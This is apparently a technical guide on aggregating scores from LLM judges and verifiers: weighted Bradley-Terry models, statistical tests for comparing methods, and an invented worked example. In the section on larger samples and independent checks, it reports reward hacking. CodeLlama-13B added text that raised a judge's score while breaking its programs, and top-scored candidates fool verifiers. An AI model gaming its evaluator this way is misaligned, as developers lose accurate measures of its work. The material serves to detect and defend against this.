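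Reliability parameters improved the soft result by 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.4 on Topical-Chat. Qian and colleagues tested statistical significance only against average probability, so these gains over plain soft Bradley-Terry may be due to chance. The comparison with temperature scaling is more impressive. Soft comparisons with reliability parameters did slightly better on SummEval and 1.5 points better on Topical-Chat, even though the researchers gave temperature scaling an unfair advantage by choosing each judge's temperatures using the human labels of the evaluation data.

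The other seven judges added little to Gemma's judgements. On SummEval, the best pooled ranking was only 0.1 points better than Gemma's, and on Topical-Chat, Gemma with hard comparisons beat every pooled method. A user without labels wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge, but the reliability parameters evidently gave it too little weight.

The hard version was also sensitive to the choice of judges. On Topical-Chat, its correlation was 60.2 with all eight judges, 52.8 with seven, 55.8 with five and 63.5 with three. The soft version's correlation ranged only from 55.1 to 59.9 for the same numbers of judges.

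On SummEval, the fitted γ_k had a correlation of 0.90 with how free each judge's comparisons were of cycles and 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. However, γ_k can't distinguish reliability from overconfidence. If a judge's probabilities follow the model exactly, doubling its log-odds doubles γ_k and gives the judge more influence without improving its ranking. Temperature scaling on labelled examples would shrink those log-odds again. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, the method also can't detect a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for longer responses.

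Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same parameter with hard comparisons to rank language models. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as comparisons accumulate, and derive confidence intervals. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals from ordinary Bradley-Terry contained them less often, and more data made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. With enough data, ordinary Bradley-Terry would still find the right order if every judge compared every pair equally often, because each judge in this model is more likely than not to prefer the stronger candidate. In that case, it would mainly misstate how certain the ranking is.

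*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested reliability parameters on 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten language models. The judges rated each text, and Ahn turned the ratings into wins, losses and ties. The parameters raised the rank correlation with human scores by 0.011 to 0.015 on SummEval and Topical-Chat. On translations, they made almost no difference with 50 texts and reduced the correlation from 0.359 to 0.349 with all 19,725. Ahn's own version, which can allow for ties and penalise extreme parameters, reached 0.363.

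In the same experiment, ordinary Bradley-Terry ranked texts using wins and losses derived from the ratings. With 50 texts, it scored within 0.007 of the average rating on all three datasets. With all the translations, it scored only 0.359, compared with 0.434 for the average. Missing comparisons may explain the gap, because 19,725 texts form nearly 200 million pairs.

### When judges don't share one order

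Using a single reliability parameter assumes that judges differ only in how well they perceive the same order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. Answer A to a coding question is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B with probability 0.62, while two general judges each prefer A with probability 0.15. The average is 0.31, so soft Bradley-Terry ranks B above A, and more comparisons only make this ranking look more certain.

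Reliability parameters don't help in this example, because all three judges agree equally strongly with the average order and so get the same γ_k. Yu and colleagues add terms for systematic disagreement, which recover the expert's separate ranking, but the consensus ranking still puts B first. The model can show that the judges disagree, but someone who can recognise the bug must decide which judge is right.

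A single model can also behave as if it had several rankings of the same items. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The answers violated this condition more than chance could explain, even when the wording and the order of presentation were fixed.

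Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each answer comes from one of several orders. The mixture often predicted new answers better than a single order did. It used the equivalent of nearly five orders for one model's moral judgements, but only one for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks, so switching between orders does not explain every inconsistency. When a judge switches between orders, soft Bradley-Terry can make two firm but opposing preferences look like a slight difference in quality, and hard Bradley-Terry keeps only the more common preference.

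## Choosing a form of score and testing the choice

The right form of a score depends mostly on how a system uses it and on how many discriminators and labels its developers have. They can therefore narrow the choice before running any comparison:

1. Name the decision that the score feeds into.
2. Count the discriminators and the labelled queries.
3. Check how reliable each discriminator is among candidates for the same query.
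4. Shortlist the forms that fit.
5. Compare them on held-out queries, using the metric that matters for the whole system.

This section uses an invented example with made-up data. A system generates 20 candidate answers to each mathematics question and returns one. Four verifiers, A to D, score every candidate between 0 and 1, and the system currently ranks candidates by their average score. Its developers have 400 labelled questions.

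### Defaults for each use

| Situation | Default | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator sorts each list | Raw score, at full precision | Candidates at the top of the scale are correct less often than those below them |
| One discriminator accepts or rejects | Recalibrated probability, with a cut-off based on the costs of mistakes | The base rate or the source of the candidates changes |
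| Several discriminators, a hundred or more labelled queries | Sum of recalibrated log-odds | The discriminators share errors, or wide margins are no more reliable than narrow ones |
| Several discriminators, a handful of labelled queries | Votes, with ties broken by average rank | More labels arrive and show that the margins are informative |
| Several discriminators, no labels | Average rank | Outside evidence shows that one discriminator is much better than the rest |
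| A judge compares pairs | Soft comparisons, averaged over both orders | Hard comparisons rank labelled candidates better, as they may if the judge's margins contradict one another |

Where to draw the line between a handful of labelled queries and a hundred is a matter of judgement. Platt scaling needs only a few hundred labelled candidates, but they should come from many queries. Binary votes held up better than continuous scores when Weaver's developers had very few labelled queries.

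A raw score can be far from usable for accepting or rejecting candidates when correct ones are rare. De Wachter and colleagues mention an evaluation in which a model's average stated probability was 0.35 and the true rate was 0.005.

If many candidates reach the same final answer, the shortlist should also include a vote among the answers, weighted by confidence. The weights need tuning. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, with ten responses, using the probability of the token "1" directly as a weight saved 32% of the computation needed for a plain vote, compared with 46% for exponential weights tuned on a tenth of the data.

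The invented case falls in the third row, so the sum of recalibrated log-odds is the leading candidate. The developers also shortlist the current average, the average rank, and votes with two ways of breaking ties.

### Checking each verifier within queries

The developers split the 400 queries at random into two halves and keep all 20 candidates for a query in the same half. They use the first half to inspect the verifiers, fit the Platt scaling and set the thresholds. Each threshold maximises TPR + TNR, which gives that verifier's votes the highest possible AUC.

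| Verifier | Within-query AUC | Share correct at scores of 0.9 or more | Platt slope | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 88% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.71 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.66 | 74% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 52% | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The problem is D, which often gives extreme scores even though only about half of the candidates it scores at 0.9 or more are correct, compared with 40% of all candidates. Its Platt slope shrinks its log-odds to less than a sixth of their original size, a correction that a plain average doesn't make.

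A low calibration error would not have been enough to show that a verifier was adequate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence and found statistically indistinguishable ECEs of 0.036 to 0.043. But agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence.

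### Five forms of score on one list

On one query, three candidates compete for first place. The other 17 lose under every form.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Average score | Average rank | Log-odds sum | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 2.15 | 3 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 2 |
| R | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 3 |

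The rank column runs from 0 for last place to 1 for first. A, B and C all put P first, but D puts it twelfth, which is enough for Q to win on both average score and average rank. The log-odds sum multiplies each verifier's log-odds by its Platt slope, so D has less influence and P wins. (Platt scaling also adds a constant for each verifier, which the table omits because it is the same for every candidate.)

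P and R tie on votes. If the average score breaks the tie, R wins, because D's high score for R counts in full again. P wins if the log-odds sum is used instead. The developers can't tell from a single query which of these choices is best, so they need the other half of the data.

### Testing the forms on held-out queries

The developers freeze the slopes and thresholds and apply all five forms to the 200 remaining queries. A random pick would be right 40% of the time, and 92% of the queries have at least one correct candidate. The table compares each form with the log-odds sum.

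| Form | Top-1 accuracy | Only log-odds sum right | Only this form right | Lead of log-odds sum, in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds sum | 66.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Average score | 59.0% | 24 | 10 | 7.0 (1.4 to 12.6) | 0.02 |
| Average rank | 61.0% | 21 | 11 | 5.0 (−0.5 to 10.5) | 0.11 |
| Votes, random tie-breaks | 61.5% | 20 | 11 | 4.5 (−0.9 to 9.9) | 0.15 |
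| Votes, average score breaks ties | 63.0% | 13 | 7 | 3.0 (−1.4 to 7.4) | 0.26 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which Card et al. (2020) describe in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same examples. It ignores queries on which both methods are right or both are wrong. If the methods were equally accurate, each remaining query would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about 2% of the time.

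A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the size of the difference. It draws 200 queries at random with replacement, keeps both methods' results for each query, and computes the difference in accuracy. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. (The intervals in the table use a normal approximation, which gives nearly the same result here.)

Running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by 4, which turns 0.024 into 0.10. The developers can avoid this correction by naming one main comparison in advance, and the natural choice is the new default against the current system. With that plan, the data support replacing the average score with the log-odds sum.

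The data don't show that the log-odds sum beats votes with tie-breaks, but its lead could be as large as 7.4 points, so they don't show that the two are equally good either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) advises stating in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and warns against reporting a non-significant result as equivalence. If the developers would give up at most 2 points for a simpler method, this test can't justify switching to votes. The log-odds sum remains the better choice because it is ahead and corrects a known fault in D.

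### How many queries a comparison needs

Let d be the share of queries on which exactly one of two methods is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of queries needed for a paired test. At the 5% level and with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²)/δ² ≈ 7.85 · d/δ².

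For a 3-point difference between methods that disagree on 10% of queries, as in the last row of the results table, N is about 870. The developers have 200 queries, so they would detect a true difference of that size only about a quarter of the time.

| Queries on which one method is right and the other wrong | 2-point difference | 3-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
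| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 2,620 | 940 |

Pairing already greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If the developers tested the two methods on separate sets of queries, they would need about 4,000 for each. Kotawala found that three of five common power formulas and tools give half the correct number for a paired test if the user multiplies their unpaired result by one minus the correlation.

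Chen and colleagues compared tree search with iterative correction on 300 database questions. Both methods were right on 73 and both were wrong on 187. Only iterative correction was right on 25, and only tree search on 15. The 3.3-point gap in accuracy has a p-value of 0.15, but the p-value depends on how many questions the methods disagree on. If they had disagreed on only ten, all in favour of iterative correction, the gap would have been the same and the p-value would have been 0.002. At the observed rate of disagreement, detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 940 questions.

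In a very small test, a modest gain can't reach statistical significance. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact paired test at the 5% level needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. On 60 tasks, that is a gap of 10 percentage points.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 200 queries and 20 disagreements, the exact test reaches the 5% level only if the split is at least 15 to 5, a gap of 5 points. A true gain of 3 points would therefore be measured as at least 5 whenever the result was significant. Card and colleagues warn that this distorts the published results if researchers report only significant ones.

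Splitting the results by subject or language makes the problem worse. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has about 26 test items for each language. If two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, a test at the 1% level would need a gap of 34 points by the usual approximation, but the gap can't be larger than 25 points, the share of items on which they disagree. Choosing a different form of score for each subject from such small groups would mostly fit noise.

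The developers could get more from the same labelled queries in two easy ways. They could swap the two halves, fitting on the second and testing on the first, which would give results for all 400 queries. At a disagreement rate of 10%, this would lower the smallest difference they could reliably detect from 6.3 points to 4.4. If they can check new answers automatically, they could also generate several lists of 20 candidates for each query and average the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions in which going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Because averaged results are fractions, the developers would then use the paired bootstrap instead of McNemar's test.

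Neither method helps if the queries are closely related, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for such relationships tripled the standard error on one reading test. Related queries should go in the same half of the split, and the bootstrap should draw them as a group.

If the developers still can't reach the required number, they should keep the default for their situation unless another form is clearly better. A lead of 1 or 2 points on a small development set is no reason to change.

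### Signs that the choice has failed

A form that won its comparison can stop working later, and some problems are visible before any test.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all candidates pass a threshold, or almost none do | The threshold lies outside the range where the scores vary | Reset it so that the share passing is close to the base rate, and drop the verifier if its within-query AUC is near 0.5 |
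| Ties decide most choices | There are too few possible vote totals for the number of candidates | Weight the votes, break ties with recalibrated scores, or stop binarising |
| The pass rate moves after a model update | The verifier's scale has changed, or the candidates have | Rescore a stored set of labelled candidates to find out which, then refit |
| The gain vanishes on new queries | The tuning fitted noise, or related queries were in both halves | Tune fewer settings, split by groups of related queries, and test again on fresh ones |
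| The top-scored candidates get worse as the system samples more | The highest scores go to candidates that fool the verifier | Cap the number of candidates, clamp or re-bin the highest scores, or add an independent check |

In the invented case, at least two candidates tie for first on 146 of the 200 test queries (73%). The tie-breaker determines which candidate ranks first on those queries, so the developers should choose it as carefully as the thresholds.

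**Model updates.** Rescoring the stored candidates separates two causes that need different remedies. If their scores have changed, the verifier's scale has moved and the old thresholds no longer mean the same thing. De Wachter and colleagues cite work on Linux kernel code in which fine-tuning shifted a detector's output threshold without changing its decision policy. If the scores are unchanged, the new candidates must be different. A higher pass rate may then mean that the generator has improved, but only new labels can show whether it has.

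Trying 19 thresholds for each of four verifiers gives 130,321 combinations. The accuracy of any one combination on 200 queries has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the best-scoring combination will probably look several points more accurate on those queries than it would be on new ones. Setting each threshold separately, as in the invented case, involves far fewer choices.

**Larger samples.** Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how accuracy depends on the number of candidates. Let u be a candidate's position in the distribution of scores for its query, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the share of candidates at that position that are correct. If scores don't tie, the accuracy of the top-scored candidate out of N is

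V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the weight N · u^(N−1) shifts towards the top of the score distribution. With 20 candidates, the winner comes from the top 5% 64% of the time. So if accuracy starts to fall only at large N, Q must decrease near the top.

In one experiment, Gui and colleagues gave a reward model 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem but not the problem itself. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. When the reward model was also given the problem, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline. Across public data from several fields, such declines were rare, and all of them involved writing code.

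They also tested a way of capping the number of candidates. On one half of the data, they checked whether the four highest-scored answers out of 32 were correct less often than average. If so, they chose the number of candidates that worked best on that half and measured the benefit on the other half. The check predicted when a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, so its main advantage is that it also suggests where to set the cap.

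A cap on N helps only where accuracy declines as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that stopping early reduced the damage in those cases but did not improve accuracy where it was still rising. Other remedies change how the system selects a candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, and its accuracy on school mathematics kept rising with N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested choosing at random among high scorers, which helped less reliably. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

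An independent check can work better than any adjustment to the scores. When Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B repeatedly revise its Python programs for school mathematics, the model added explanations that raised the judge's score but stopped the programs from running. Accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single unrevised program. When the judge also used the results of running each program, accuracy rose to 42.2%.

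If only the top 0.1% of scores are misleading, they can change accuracy by at most 2 percentage points with 20 candidates, but by as much as 63 with 1,000. Developers who want to sample more candidates should first label candidate lists of the new length.
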